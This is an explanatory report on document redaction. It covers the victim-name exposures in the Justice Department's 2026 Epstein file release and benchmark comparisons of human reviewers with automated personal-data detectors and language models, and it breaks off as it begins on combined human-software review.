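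Duplicate emails made redaction harder because reviewers had to hide a name in every copy. If they have a 95% chance of hiding it in each copy, and there are five copies, the chance that they hide it in all five is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If they miss one, a reader who compares the copies can see which name the department wanted to hide.

Photographs had the same problem. The AP reporters found a set of more than 100 images of a young woman in which the department had blacked out nearly everything except the last image, which showed her face. New York Times reporters found dozens of uncensored photos of naked young people whose faces were visible, although the department had said it redacted every nude or pornographic image in the release.

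Readers could recover the text by double-clicking because it had been covered but not deleted. It isn't clear who covered it, because the department published documents as it had collected them, including any existing redactions. When a judge later asked about a 2007 draft indictment, for example, the department replied that its copy had arrived with the redactions and that it couldn't find an unredacted one, according to ABC News' *DOJ declines to turn over additional Epstein files, says redactions were appropriate* (2026).

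The same caution applies to the December release. Wyatt found that the department had redacted the text properly in the PDFs he examined. But the department also posted court records and other documents that were already public, and left its usual "EFTA" page numbers off them. If text is readable under a redaction box in one of those documents, a court, a law firm or another agency may have drawn the box.

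The department was still responsible for what it published. A paralegal who gives an agent a document redacted by another firm is in the same position, because she can't assume that the other firm deleted the redacted text.

### One page in a thousand, and most of the names checked

On February 1, Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, said the errors affected about 0.001% of the materials. The department soon told CNN that people had found victims' identifying information on 0.1% of released pages, a figure 100 times as high. If both figures refer to pages, they amount to about 35 and 3,500 pages out of 3.5 million.

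The lower figure isn't believable. Edwards and Henderson had reported thousands of failures within 48 hours, and the Journal found several women's full names more than 100 times each. The higher figure is more plausible, but it is a minimum because it counts only the pages someone had already found.

The Journal checked the full names of 47 victims and found 43 of them unredacted, or 91%. More than two dozen belonged to people who were minors when Epstein abused them.

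The 91% may be too high for all victims, because the article doesn't explain how the reporters chose the 47 names. If they started with women who had already complained, they would have found more exposed names than in a random sample. A more cautious estimate uses the nearly 100 survivors for whom Edwards and Henderson had reported failures. The table compares these survivors with the two lists of people the department was supposed to protect, assuming that every survivor in this group was on both lists.

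| What is counted | Share exposed |
|---|---|
| All materials, according to Blanche | 0.001% |
| Released pages, according to the department | 0.1% |
| Victims and relatives on the department's list of more than 1,200 | about 8% |
| Victims on the lawyers' list of 350 | about 29% |
| Victims whose names the Journal checked | 91% |

The 8% and 29% are also closer to minimums than full counts, because they include only people whose problems two lawyers reported in the first two days.

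Missing names on just 0.1% of pages can expose nearly every victim. As a hypothetical example, suppose a release of 3.5 million pages names 350 victims on 100 pages each, with no more than one victim to a page. Reviewers then have 35,000 pages with a name to remove. If they miss 10% of those, a name remains on 3,500 pages, or 0.1% of the release.

But each victim is safe only if the reviewers catch her name all 100 times. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, so almost certainly all 350 would be exposed. To reduce each victim's risk of exposure to 5%, reviewers would have to miss no more than about one mention in 2,000.

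Misses usually cluster, so the real result would be less extreme. At the other extreme, all 3,500 bad pages could expose the same 35 people and none of the other 315. A page rate of 0.1% could therefore mean that anywhere from a tenth of the victims to all of them are exposed. Officials who quote only the page rate leave out the number of victims exposed, which matters most to the victims.

The page rate helps with planning the repairs, because someone has to fix each page. But one page may be enough to harm a victim, especially when anyone can search the files for her name. One woman told the court that she had received death threats after 51 entries included her private banking information. Others reported online harassment.

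If a paralegal removes her only client's name from 38 of the 39 pages it appears on, she has redacted 97% of those pages but has not protected the client, who is still named on the remaining page.

### Whether a search would have caught the names

Edwards and Henderson say they gave the department the list of 350 victims on December 4, about two weeks before the first release. In their letter to the judges, they argued that the department "needed only to type each victim's name into its own search function" and redact the results before publishing.

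They are clearly right about many of the exposed names. The Journal found that more than two dozen minors' full names were still available through the department's own search page two days after the release. One person could run 350 searches in a day, although handling the results would take longer, especially for common names.

A search would still have missed misspelled names, faces in photographs, and addresses on pages that don't name the victim. The department told the court in July that it couldn't run meaningful checks for victims' details in handwritten notes. The release also exposed a picture of one woman's driver's license, and a search would have found her name there only if text recognition had read it correctly.

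Blanche acknowledged mistakes but pointed to the volume of the files, which he said would make a stack of paper as high as two Eiffel Towers, and to the 60 days his lawyers had spent on them. "We knew there would be mistakes," he said. The volume and pace reasonably explain why people missed names while reading, but not why nobody searched for the names afterward, since a computer can search millions of pages quickly.

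The department has a better excuse for some of the errors, because its list of victims kept changing. Victims' lawyers supplied more names during the review, so a page that a reviewer had correctly cleared could later count as a failure. The department also decided that some people it had first treated as victims were not, and stopped redacting their names in files it reviewed after that. Both changes would have produced inconsistent redactions even if every reviewer had been careful. But they don't excuse missing the 350 names, which were on the lawyers' list before either release.

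Fixing the errors was also slow and unreliable. Edwards told officials about the problem within an hour of the release. The department withdrew several thousand documents and said it would ideally repost corrected versions within 24 to 36 hours. According to Edwards, the department expected victims to find each exposed detail themselves and send a link, and some had to send more than 100 links.

### Too much hidden as well

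Reviewers also hid information in the same release that should have been public. Katie Phang, a lawyer and journalist who is suing the department, pointed out a redacted email address that belonged to Epstein, although the January protocol explicitly required reviewers to leave his email addresses visible. In another email, from 2014, reviewers hid the address of the scout who had recruited a victim but left the victim's address visible.

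We would expect hundreds of people working quickly with complicated instructions to remove too much in some places and too little in others. Telling reviewers to remove more doesn't solve this, because a reviewer who hides the wrong email address still exposes the victim.

Some of the disputed redactions were deliberate. The department redacted or withheld about 200,000 pages under legal privileges, such as attorney-client privilege. The Act doesn't list these privileges among its exceptions, but the department argues that Congress would have had to remove them explicitly. It also hid the faces of nearly all women in photographs because it couldn't tell who was a victim, which seems sensible given the harm a mistake could do.

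Over-redaction is harder to measure than a missed name because outsiders can't see what is under the box. To address this, the law requires the department to publish a written justification for every redaction. But Rye (2026), in *The Justice Department Wrote Down How to Make the Epstein Files Disappear*, points out that a document tagged as a duplicate or non-responsive has no redactions and therefore needs no justification. The department collected more than 6 million pages and published about 3.5 million. It attributes the difference largely to duplicates and to collecting too much, but outsiders can't check how many of the tags were right.

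In June 2026, Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered the Justice Department to unredact several files or explain why it couldn't (CBS News, *Judge orders DOJ to either unredact more Epstein files or explain why*). The department defended its redactions, saying, for example, that it had hidden the senders and recipients of some emails to protect victims' names, and that messages victims had written could look disturbing without context. By the end of July, Sullivan was reviewing whether the redactions were proper (Scripps News, *Judge reviewing whether DOJ over-redacted Epstein documents*, 2026).

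### The audit and the lawsuits

The department's inspector general announced a review of the release in April 2026 (AP, 2026). It covers how the department collected and redacted the files, and how it handled complaints after publishing them. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Department of Justice’s Compliance* is listed as ongoing, with a public report to follow when it is finished. That report could show how many of the exposed names the software had highlighted. This is the most useful thing to learn about the process, because it would show whether reviewers mostly ignored names highlighted on the screen or whether the list or the software failed to flag them.

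In a lawsuit filed on April 27, Phang argues that the department missed the deadline, redacted documents improperly and withheld records that the law covers. The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026) describes a long dispute over documents in foreign languages, which the department had set aside because its first-level reviewers couldn't tell whether the Act covered them. Sullivan ordered the department to start reviewing them, and on October 28 an appeals court refused to pause that order. The department maintains that the law doesn't require this review and that Phang has no right to sue.

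On November 9, Sullivan also ordered the release of handwritten FBI notes from interviews with a woman who says Epstein abused her as a child. The Justice Department had already redacted the notes, but it appealed the order on November 17 (Jana, 2026, *Justice Department Appeals Order to Release Epstein FBI Interview Notes*).

Sullivan had given the department until December 1 to produce its administrative record, the documents behind its decisions about the release. Phang hopes these will show what reviewers were told to black out. But Raw Story's *Buried detail in Trump DOJ’s Epstein declaration renders it 'worthless'* (2026) quotes Michael Popok, a trial lawyer and critic of the department, who says the record the department filed was a page and a half long and left out nine training videos. Popok also thinks officials probably used Everlaw's AI translation on the foreign-language files,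 though his evidence is mainly that the software has the feature.

In a separate case in California, the department is accused of publishing identifying information about more than 100 survivors. Google and the AI company xAI are accused of continuing to republish it. All three have asked the court to dismiss the claims and argue that the disclosure wasn't willful, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional*. Correcting every file on the department's website would not remove copies held by other companies.

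## How automated detectors work and how they compare with people

The software that helped the Epstein reviewers could highlight only the names on a list, but newer detectors can find names that nobody has listed. The best now miss fewer identifiers than a single careful reader on the kinds of text their developers prepared them for, but many do much worse on unfamiliar text.

### One sentence through four detectors

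In this invented example, a nurse types a note about a patient named Olivia Strong: "saw olivia strong at TCH on 3/3, pain 4/10, Parkinson's stable, only vet in Harlow Creek, cell 555-0142". TCH is the local hospital. The table shows what each main type of detector would probably do with the note, based on failures researchers have documented.

| Text | Should it go? | Patterns | Word lists | Trained model | Language model with instructions |
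|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| olivia strong | Yes | misses | removes "olivia", may miss "strong" | may miss it without capitals | usually removes |
| TCH | Yes | misses | removes if listed | often misses | removes if told what it means |
| 3/3 | Yes | removes | misses | usually removes | usually removes |
| 4/10 | No | removes | keeps | usually keeps | usually keeps |
| Parkinson's | No | keeps | removes | usually keeps | usually keeps |
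| only vet | Yes | misses | misses | usually misses | removes if told to |
| Harlow Creek | Yes | misses | removes if listed | usually removes | usually removes |
| 555-0142 | Yes | removes | misses | usually removes | usually removes |

A pattern describes the shape of an identifier, such as three digits, a hyphen and four more digits. Patterns work well for fixed formats, but a rule that treats any two numbers separated by a slash as a date will mistake a pain score of 4/10 for April 10.

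Word lists cover names and places. A detector that relies on them will mistake "Parkinson's" for a surname, as the clinic clerk did, unless someone adds an exception. If the list includes "Strong", the detector will also remove that word from "strong pulse".

A trained model learns from text in which people have marked the identifiers, and it uses the surrounding words to recognize new ones. It can therefore tell that London is a surname in "Mr. Jack London was examined". Privacy Filter, a free detector from the AI company OpenAI, works this way. For each fragment of text, it chooses among 33 labels (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*). One label means ordinary text. The others cover eight categories of identifier, with four labels each to show whether the fragment begins, continues, ends or makes up the whole identifier. The detector then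 picks the sequence of labels that fits together best, and users can adjust this step to remove more or less text.

Names that are also ordinary words are still hard for trained models. Hartman, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes*, trained a model that missed only 116 of 15,201 identifiers. Nine of the misses were names, all of them also dictionary words, such as "Guy" in "saw Guy in PT". Capital letters matter too. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, tested Presidio, a free Microsoft toolkit that uses patterns for numbers and a trained model for names. In their simulated example, it finds the name in "hey Olivia" but misses it in "hey olivia".

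A language model takes instructions in plain English, so a user can ask it to remove mentions of jobs or tell it that TCH is a hospital. The model can list the identifiers for a program to delete, or it can rewrite the text itself. Rewriting is riskier because the model may change or invent other details.

### The Oxford study

*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* tested four specialized detectors and five language models on 3,650 records from Oxford's hospitals. The records, mostly reports on scans and tissue samples, contained about 480,000 words, of which 17,496 were identifying. Two clinicians marked each record and then agreed on a final version.

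| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 0.986 | 0.967 |
| Microsoft's Azure de-identification service | 0.950 | 0.928 |
| GPT-4 with ten examples | 0.924 | 0.874 |
| AnonCAT, after training on local records | 0.850 | 0.978 |
| GPT-3.5 with ten examples | 0.807 | 0.856 |
| Llama 3 8B with five examples | 0.990 | 0.077 |

The last row shows why recall alone is a poor guide. Llama 3 8B, a small language model, removed about 12 harmless words, including diagnoses and symptoms, for every identifying one. Another small model, Gemma 7B, invented medical history and treatment advice.

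The clinicians' row isn't directly comparable with the others, because the researchers scored the software against the version both clinicians had agreed on but scored the clinicians against their most senior colleague alone. All the clinicians' disagreements were oversights, so the precision of 0.967 means that 3.3% of the words the other clinicians marked were real identifiers that the senior clinician had missed, rather than harmless words.

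We can correct for this by measuring both against everything either of them found. The senior clinician's recall is then about 0.967 and the others' stays at about 0.986, so a single clinician missed between 1.4% and 3.3% of the identifying words, compared with 5.0% for Azure and 7.6% for GPT-4. The clinicians still did better, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

GPT-4 scored higher than Azure on names (0.988 against 0.976), record numbers (0.966 against 0.913) and phone numbers. It did worse mainly on hospital names and staff members' professional details. The category scores imply that its recall on these and a few rarer items was about 0.79, compared with 0.90 for Azure. The name scores don't show which system protects patients better, because only 31 of the 6,901 words in names belonged to patients or their relatives.

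Performance also depended on the type of report. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.949 on general tissue reports, which follow a template, but 0.672 on X-ray reports about arms and hands, which have less structure and often mention fractures named after people. Azure and the retrained AnonCAT varied less.

The researchers ran these tests between April and June 2024, so the language models are now old. The records aren't public, which makes it hard for anyone else to repeat the comparison with newer models.

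### Newer detectors on medical notes

Software did better in another test. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) compares two physicians with several detectors on the same hospital notes. The table shows recall for the two largest categories listed in the comparison.

| | 1,463 dates | 1,023 caregivers' names |
|---|---|---|
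| First physician | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Second physician | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Model trained on real hospital notes | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Model trained on synthetic notes | 99.7% | 95.3% |
| OpenAI's general-purpose detector | 82.5% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small language model | 77.8% | 87.0% |

The model trained on hospital notes did at least as well as the physicians in both categories, and it found every patient's name. The physicians' scores may be slightly too high if their own markings went into the gold standard, as such markings usually do.

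OpenAI's Privacy Filter found only 12.6% of the healthcare organizations and none of the 31 mentions of a profession. It has no category for either. Someone who installs a general detector and assumes it covers the HIPAA list would leave many identifiers in the text.

*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) reports a test on nursing notes with 889 identifiers, which appear to be half of the MIT collection. A system that combined a trained model with a locally run language model missed ten, for a recall of 0.989. At the rates in the MIT study, an average doctor would have missed about 169, the best doctor about 53, and three doctors together about 18. MIT's own program, with its lists of local names, missed 24.

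The new system's precision was only 0.54, so it removed roughly 740 harmless passages. That is about one every 225 words across half the collection, which many users could tolerate. An older detector, from Stanford and Penn, had a recall of about 0.96 on the nursing notes, close to the new system's. But its recall on discharge summaries was 21 percentage points lower than the new system's.

People and software both miss some identifiers. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), the annotators had systematically overlooked local terms such as "TCH" and the codes for operating rooms. Experts rechecked the ten notes where the software and the gold standard disagreed most, and added 227 missed identifiers to the gold standard. The basic detector's measured recall on those notes fell from 0.972 to 0.847, although its output hadn't changed. The effect would be smaller on a typical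 note. Recall rose to 0.980 when the researchers described the local terms in the model's instructions. A trained model would have needed new examples to learn the terms.

### A detector that cleans notes for a language model

Morpheus does almost exactly what our clinic clerk does. It removes identifiers from Greek or English medical notes on an ordinary hospital computer, then passes the cleaned text to a language model. Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (*Morpheus*, 2026) tested it on 500 synthetic Greek discharge summaries. It removed 98.5% of the direct identifiers and 93.4% of the quasi-identifiers, such as admission dates and hospital names.

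Even so, 42% of the notes still contained at least part of an identifier. That is what the formula *rⁿ* predicts for the average note, which had about 16 identifiers, at the overall recall of 0.966. How serious this is depends on what we count:

- 210 notes (42%) had some identifier left, most often part of the hospital's name or address from the letterhead;
- 52 notes (10.4%) had something linked to the patient, usually part of a date;
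- three notes (0.6%) had a complete detail linked to the patient, such as a relative's phone number.

No patient's own full name, date of birth, phone number or ID number remained in any note. This is encouraging, but real notes are probably messier. The researchers also gave Morpheus the text directly, so they didn't test how well it handles scanned pages.

### What OpenAI's Privacy Filter misses

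Privacy Filter is small enough to run on a laptop, so a paralegal could use it without sending the original file to anyone. On OpenAI's main test, a large collection of synthetic text in several languages, its recall was 0.98 and its precision 0.94. On a separate collection of synthetic legal questions and medical consultations, recall dropped to 0.795 and precision to 0.414. Precision was low partly because that collection counts only details about the person asking the question, so flagging anyone else's details is scored as an error. After training on a tenth of the collection, the detector scored 0.96 on both measures.

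De Bourcy and colleagues found that the detector relies heavily on nearby clues. They wrote simple English sentences in which the clue came before the identifier ("This is my home landline number"), came after it, or was missing. The table shows recall in each case.

| Identifier | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Phone numbers | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
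| Dates | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Home addresses | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| All eight categories | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

A client file has many identifiers without clues, such as a phone number at the bottom of an email or a column of dates in a spreadsheet. The detector also found only 67% of identifiers when the digits were written as words, as they might be in a call transcript. The test sentences are artificial, so the exact figures may not carry over to real documents, but home addresses look like a serious weakness.

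Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the detector independently on 32 collections. Its recall was 0.82 on the medical questions and 0.81 on the legal ones, close to OpenAI's own result, but only 0.49 on financial documents in English. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, reached 0.95 on the medical questions. Privacy Filter did best on email addresses and phone numbers and worst on people's names, where its F1 averaged 0.40 and was below 0.04 in Farsi and Ukrainian text. Uppala counted a name as found only if the detector marked its exact beginning and end, so some detections scored as errors would still have hidden the name.

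OpenAI's own documentation warns against treating the tool as a guarantee of anonymity, and recommends keeping human review in legal and medical work.

### Social Security numbers and math lessons

Social Security numbers should be among the easiest things for software to find. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) tested four widely used detectors on scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. For the documents that contained a Social Security number, the table shows the share in which each detector found one.

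| Detector | Recall |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.97 |
| Google's data loss prevention service | 0.93 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.77 |
| Microsoft Azure's language service | 0.70 |

The researchers were interested in 11 types of sensitive information. Social Security numbers and age were the only types that all four detectors supported, and seven types had no support from any detector. The researchers therefore had people review the 400,000 pages instead. They also cite a 2026 test by Xu and colleagues in which language models did worse than simple pattern matching on Social Security numbers.

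Presidio did much worse on records of online math lessons. A tutoring company had used it, with some added rules, to redact 1,000 sessions. Zhou and colleagues found 159 messages with names it had missed. Their corrected collection has 1,424 names, so the system missed roughly one in nine. In about 65% of the messages it redacted, it had removed something that wasn't personal, such as part of an equation.

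The researchers then ran Presidio and six language models on the corrected collection.

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, larger standard model | 0.747 | 0.254 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.764 | 0.888 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.730 | 0.934 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.720 | 0.800 |

The language models in this table had information about which parts of each session were about math. They found about as many identifiers as Presidio but removed far less of the lesson. Presidio flagged 3,386 false dates in a collection with three real ones, while Gemini flagged 16. Still, every system missed about a quarter of the identifiers.

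A detector's good result in one field is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do in another. Microsoft's medical service scored best in the Oxford study, while Microsoft's general language service came last in the test on Social Security numbers. Presidio came first in that test but removed much of the useful content from the math lessons.

### Page images

The results look far worse on pictures of pages. In *LeakageBench*, Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov (2026) collected 500 pages of business documents and asked each system to draw boxes around identifiers such as names, contact details and case numbers. A page failed if the system missed any of them. Even the best systems, including GPT-5.5 with tools for zooming and cropping, failed on 96.8% of the pages that contained an identifier.

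This figure greatly overstates how often such systems fail to notice an identifier. To count as correct, a box had to match the researchers' box closely:

overlap score = area the two boxes share / total area they cover together

A box had to score at least 0.75 for the benchmark to count an identifier as covered. A box that covers a whole name but is twice as large as necessary scores only 0.5, so the benchmark counts the name as exposed. When the researchers ignored whether the system had labeled the type of identifier correctly, GPT-5.5 with tools still failed on 2,549 of about 4,300 important identifiers. But in 98.9% of those failures, its box overlapped the identifier. Only about 23 identifiers had no box touching them.

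The published figures show that GPT-5.5 was much better at noticing identifiers than at drawing boxes around them. Some of the overlapping boxes would have hidden only part of an identifier, but the figures don't show how many.

Detectors that first convert the page to text can't remove identifiers that the conversion misses. Amazon's text recognition failed to recover 14.6% of the important identifiers. If the paralegal then gives the agent the page image, the agent may still be able to read them.

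### Secrets that aren't names or numbers

A client often wants to hide a fact, such as the lowest settlement offer they would accept. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tests whether redaction hides such facts, using 514 real texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state. It pairs the texts with written policies, such as keeping negotiation terms confidential, and breaks the texts into 8,053 facts that a reader could infer. A language model then checks which of these a reader could still infer after redaction.

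| Method | Sensitive facts removed | Harmless facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking words, most secure result | 51.6% | 72.8% |
| Rewriting once with GPT-5 | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| Rewriting twice with GPT-5 mini | 80.9% | 37.6% |

After masking, the surrounding sentences still implied about half of the sensitive facts. Rewriting removed more of them, but the most secure version kept little more than a third of the harmless facts. An agent would have trouble drafting a useful letter from what was left.

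These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But part of the difficulty comes from the task itself, because the facts the agent needs are often closely connected to the ones the client wants to hide.

### How the mistakes differ

Software tends to repeat a mistake every time the same unfamiliar format appears. Hartman and colleagues trained a model on discharge notes and tested it on radiology notes, where its recall was only 0.657. Of its 597 misses, 577 were the seven-digit record number at the top of the note. Adding one rule for that number raised recall to 0.994.

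People's mistakes are less predictable, because they mostly come from lapses of attention. A person who catches a record number on 50 pages can miss it on the 51st, and adding a rule won't prevent that.

A systematic error is more dangerous if nobody discovers it. If the hospital had released Hartman's radiology notes without checking, nearly every patient's record number would have been visible. But systematic errors are easier to find in advance, because they usually show up in a small sample of documents. If we test a person on ten pages, we learn much less about how she will do on the next hundred.

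Correcting software can also cause new errors. Before the Oxford researchers retrained AnonCAT, it found only 24% of phone numbers because it didn't recognize internal extensions and pager numbers. Afterward, it found 99% of phone numbers, but the share of names it found fell from 98.1% to 78.5%. An organization that customizes a detector has to retest every category, including those that worked before.

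Since people and software often miss different things, using both should catch more than either alone. But the local hospital terms show that this won't always help.

### Time, money and lost text

Software is much cheaper for large collections. The Oxford group spent $1,000 on computing to run the specialized detectors and to run each of the five language models four times, with different numbers of examples. That comes to about a cent per record per run, though the developers of two detectors provided them free. The MIT group paid about 44 cents each time a doctor read a note of similar length.

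Software is also fast. Morpheus took about three seconds per note on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory and finished all 500 notes in under half an hour. But for a single 40-page file, the paralegal would spend most of her time installing the software and checking that it works on her documents.

GPT-4 and the Azure service run in the cloud, so an organization has to send them the names it wants to hide. The Oxford researchers worked inside the hospital group's own cloud account, but a paralegal who pastes a client file into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a redacted copy has already disclosed the file to the provider. Detectors that run locally avoid this disclosure. In the Bordeaux study, Dorémus and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a language model that can run on a personal computer, and it removed every identifier from 93.3% of the notes that contained any. It left names in four of the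 3,000 notes, and only one of those names belonged to a patient.

False alarms also take up people's time. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) used a language model to look for exposed personal data on 87,080 screens that people could reach through links in text messages. The model flagged 1,916 screens, and two reviewers had to check them all, confirming 553, or 29%. The reviewers initially disagreed on some screens, with one confirming 538 and the other 677.

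If nobody reviews what the detector flags, it deletes harmless text, and the agent works without it. Morpheus altered only 2.8% of the medical terms that should have stayed, but three-quarters of those were drug names or terms named after people. It replaces what it removes with realistic fictional details, so a drug might become a person's name. An agent summarizing the note would see no gap, so it might not realize that a drug was missing.

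### Where software beats one reader

The table lists the comparisons with people and the main results that have no human score. All figures are recall, measured over identifiers except for secrets in emails and essays, where it is measured over facts.

| Texts | People | Software | Same texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT nursing notes | 0.81 for one doctor, 0.98 for three | 0.967 for MIT's program | Yes, but the researchers built the program using these notes |
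| Half of the MIT notes, apparently | As above | 0.989 for the 2026 combination | Mostly; the doctors read the whole collection |
| MIT nursing notes | 0.81 for one doctor | 0.766 for a model trained on other records | Yes, but with a different gold standard |
| Oxford records | 0.967 to 0.986 | 0.950 for Azure, 0.924 for GPT-4 | Yes, after the correction above |
| Dates in the 2026 hospital notes | 0.988 and 0.993 | 0.999 for the best model, 0.825 for OpenAI's | Yes |
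| Caregivers' names in the same notes | 0.992 and 0.994 | 0.994 for the best model, 0.847 for OpenAI's | Yes |
| Greek discharge summaries | No unaided readers | 0.966 | No comparison |
| Math lessons | No unaided readers | 0.58 to 0.78 | No comparison |
| Scanned Social Security numbers | No separate readers | 0.70 to 0.97 | No comparison |
| Secrets in emails and essays | No human redactors | 0.81 at most | No comparison |

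A detector adapted to a set of medical notes now finds routine identifiers in them at least as well as a good reader, and much better than a tired or hurried one. The 2026 combination did slightly better on the nursing notes than three doctors together, but the doctors removed far less harmless text, with an average precision of 0.98.

Unadapted general detectors usually do worse than people. The third row is important because Hartman and colleagues wrote that software had already surpassed human annotators, but they were comparing its recall of at least 97% on other records with the MIT doctors' 81%. When they tested a model on the MIT notes after training it on other records, its recall was lower than the average doctor's. Most of its misses were local terms such as "MICU", an intensive care unit. Excluding places, its recall was 89.1%.

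In Bordeaux, Mistral 7B and the experts had similar failure rates, but the rates count different kinds of failure. The model left at least one identifier in 6.7% of the notes the experts had marked as identifying. The experts found nothing in at least 6.5% of the notes that contained identifiers.

How detectors compare can also depend on the labels used to score them. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, examined a popular benchmark that labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. They had a language model relabel that benchmark and a second one under stricter definitions. In five categories of the first benchmark, such as credit card and passport numbers, 59% to 86% of the examples labeled as identifiers in either set of labels were labeled that way only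 in the original set. Their own detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels, but in only 9 under the original ones.

None of these studies had people and software redact the same client file of contracts, letters and emails. The Enron emails in RedacBench are probably the closest material, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to redact them by hand. So we don't know whether a detector would miss more than our paralegal does, particularly when she must decide which ordinary details would identify her client.

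## Combining people and software, and checking the result

Our paralegal doesn't have to choose between her own reading and a detector's. She can combine them in three ways:

- The software marks what it finds, and she corrects its marks.
- She redacts the file, and the software then searches for anything she left.
- They work separately on the original, and she removes everything that either of them marked.

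### What two separate passes can achieve

Suppose the software finds 95% of the identifiers and the paralegal finds 81%, like the average doctor in the MIT study. If they work separately, an identifier stays in the file only when both miss it. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0095, or 0.95%, of the identifiers, so together they find 99.05%. By the formula used for the MIT doctors, about 91% of files with ten identifiers would then be clean, compared with 60% for the software alone and 12% for the paralegal alone.

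The real figure is probably lower, because some identifiers are hard for both people and software to catch. A mistyped date may fit none of the software's patterns, and a tired reader may also miss it. The MIT doctors' misses overlapped in the same way. The table shows how large an effect this overlap has.

| Share of the software's misses that the paralegal also misses | Combined recall | Ten-identifier files left clean |
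|---|---|---|
| 19% (independent) | 0.991 | 91% |
| 31% (like a second MIT doctor) | 0.985 | 86% |
| 50% | 0.975 | 78% |
| 100% | 0.950 | 60% |

The last row also describes someone who looks only at the software's marks and never searches the rest of the text.

The overlap in what readers miss can be large. In *Evaluating the effects of machine pre-annotation and an interactive annotation interface* (South, Mowery and colleagues, 2014), seven people marked the same 350 medical documents. One reader's recall was 0.66, and all seven together reached 0.92. If their misses had been independent, they would have reached 0.9995 together. Part of the gap may come from the task, since the readers also had to mark disease names and medical devices and put everything in the right category.

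Combining several readers' marks also combines their false alarms. In the same test, precision fell from 0.82 for one reader to 0.61 for seven. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem when they pooled 13 detectors in *The Text Beside the Image*. On Enron emails, the detectors caught 99.1% of the words in people's names but also removed 38% of the other words. Some of those were probably real identifiers, because the answer key came from the message headers. Even so, an agent would struggle to use the text that remained.

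A person can limit this damage by checking each mark that only one detector made, which is practical for a 40-page file. This is better than removing only what two detectors agree on. When Maier and colleagues tried that on the emails, the number of names left in plain text rose from 152 to 1,816. *Efficient and Accurate Extracting of Unstructured EHRs on Cancer Therapy Responses* describes a medical project whose team ran software and human annotation in parallel and removed everything either one found, without checking the disagreements.

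### When the software goes first

South and colleagues also tested what happens when people start from a program's marks. Their seven annotators each read 525 documents. A program built for US veterans' hospitals had already marked about half of them. The program had never processed documents like these. It found only 20% of the items, and about two-thirds of its marks were wrong.

| | By hand | Starting from the marks |
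|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Seconds per item | 13.7 | 13.6 |

The marks saved no time, probably because deleting a bad mark took about as long as finding a good one. The annotators also left enough bad marks in place to lower their precision. Recall hardly changed, so they evidently kept searching the unmarked text. People would soon stop trusting a program this poor, but South and colleagues warn that they may rely too much on marks that are usually right.

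Jonnagaddala and colleagues used better software, a version of the MIT program adapted to Australian records. It found 82% to 85% of what their annotators marked. The first annotator took 10.8 hours to review 700 pathology reports with the software's marks and 24.7 hours to review 700 without them. The annotator's recall was 94.4% with the marks and 95.5% without.

The saving looks large, but the small loss may be an underestimate, because the people who made the gold standard for the marked reports had also seen the marks. If the program left a name unmarked and everyone then overlooked it, it would not count as a miss. The study therefore can't rule out the problem that South and colleagues warn about.

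The Australian group recommended that one person mark the reports and a second check them, which took 37.4 hours in all. Starting from the software's marks took 27.8 hours, and two independent readings took 55.2. The group made this recommendation partly because agreement was lower on the reports the software had marked first. This is weak evidence against the software, because the agreement figure for those reports compares the program with each annotator, while the other figures compare two people.

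The most favorable result comes from *Transforming Redaction* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a trial by the software company Foxit of its own product. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Foxit. For the trial, freelancers redacted three documents with 48 pages and 147 sensitive items.

| Method | Sensitive items removed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| By hand in Adobe Acrobat | 91.4% | 19.1 |
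| With iDox.ai Redact, the vendor's tool | 97.1% | 15.8 |
| With a competitor's tool | 89.5% | 17.7 |

At these rates, a freelancer would miss about 13 of the 147 items when redacting by hand and about four with iDox.ai. The improvement with iDox.ai is statistically significant, but the difference between the competitor's tool and redacting by hand is not. Peng and colleagues suggest that the competitor's tool did poorly because people had to find some kinds of information themselves.

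The vendor stood to benefit from both results, and it chose the documents. The accuracy score also counts only sensitive items, so a tool could remove half the harmless text without lowering its score. The trial is reasonable evidence that a good tool can help an ordinary worker, but buyers shouldn't expect the same gain on their own files.

### Whether people search the unmarked text

None of these experiments measured how often people catch an identifier that software left unmarked, compared with how often they catch the same one unaided. The evidence on this is indirect.

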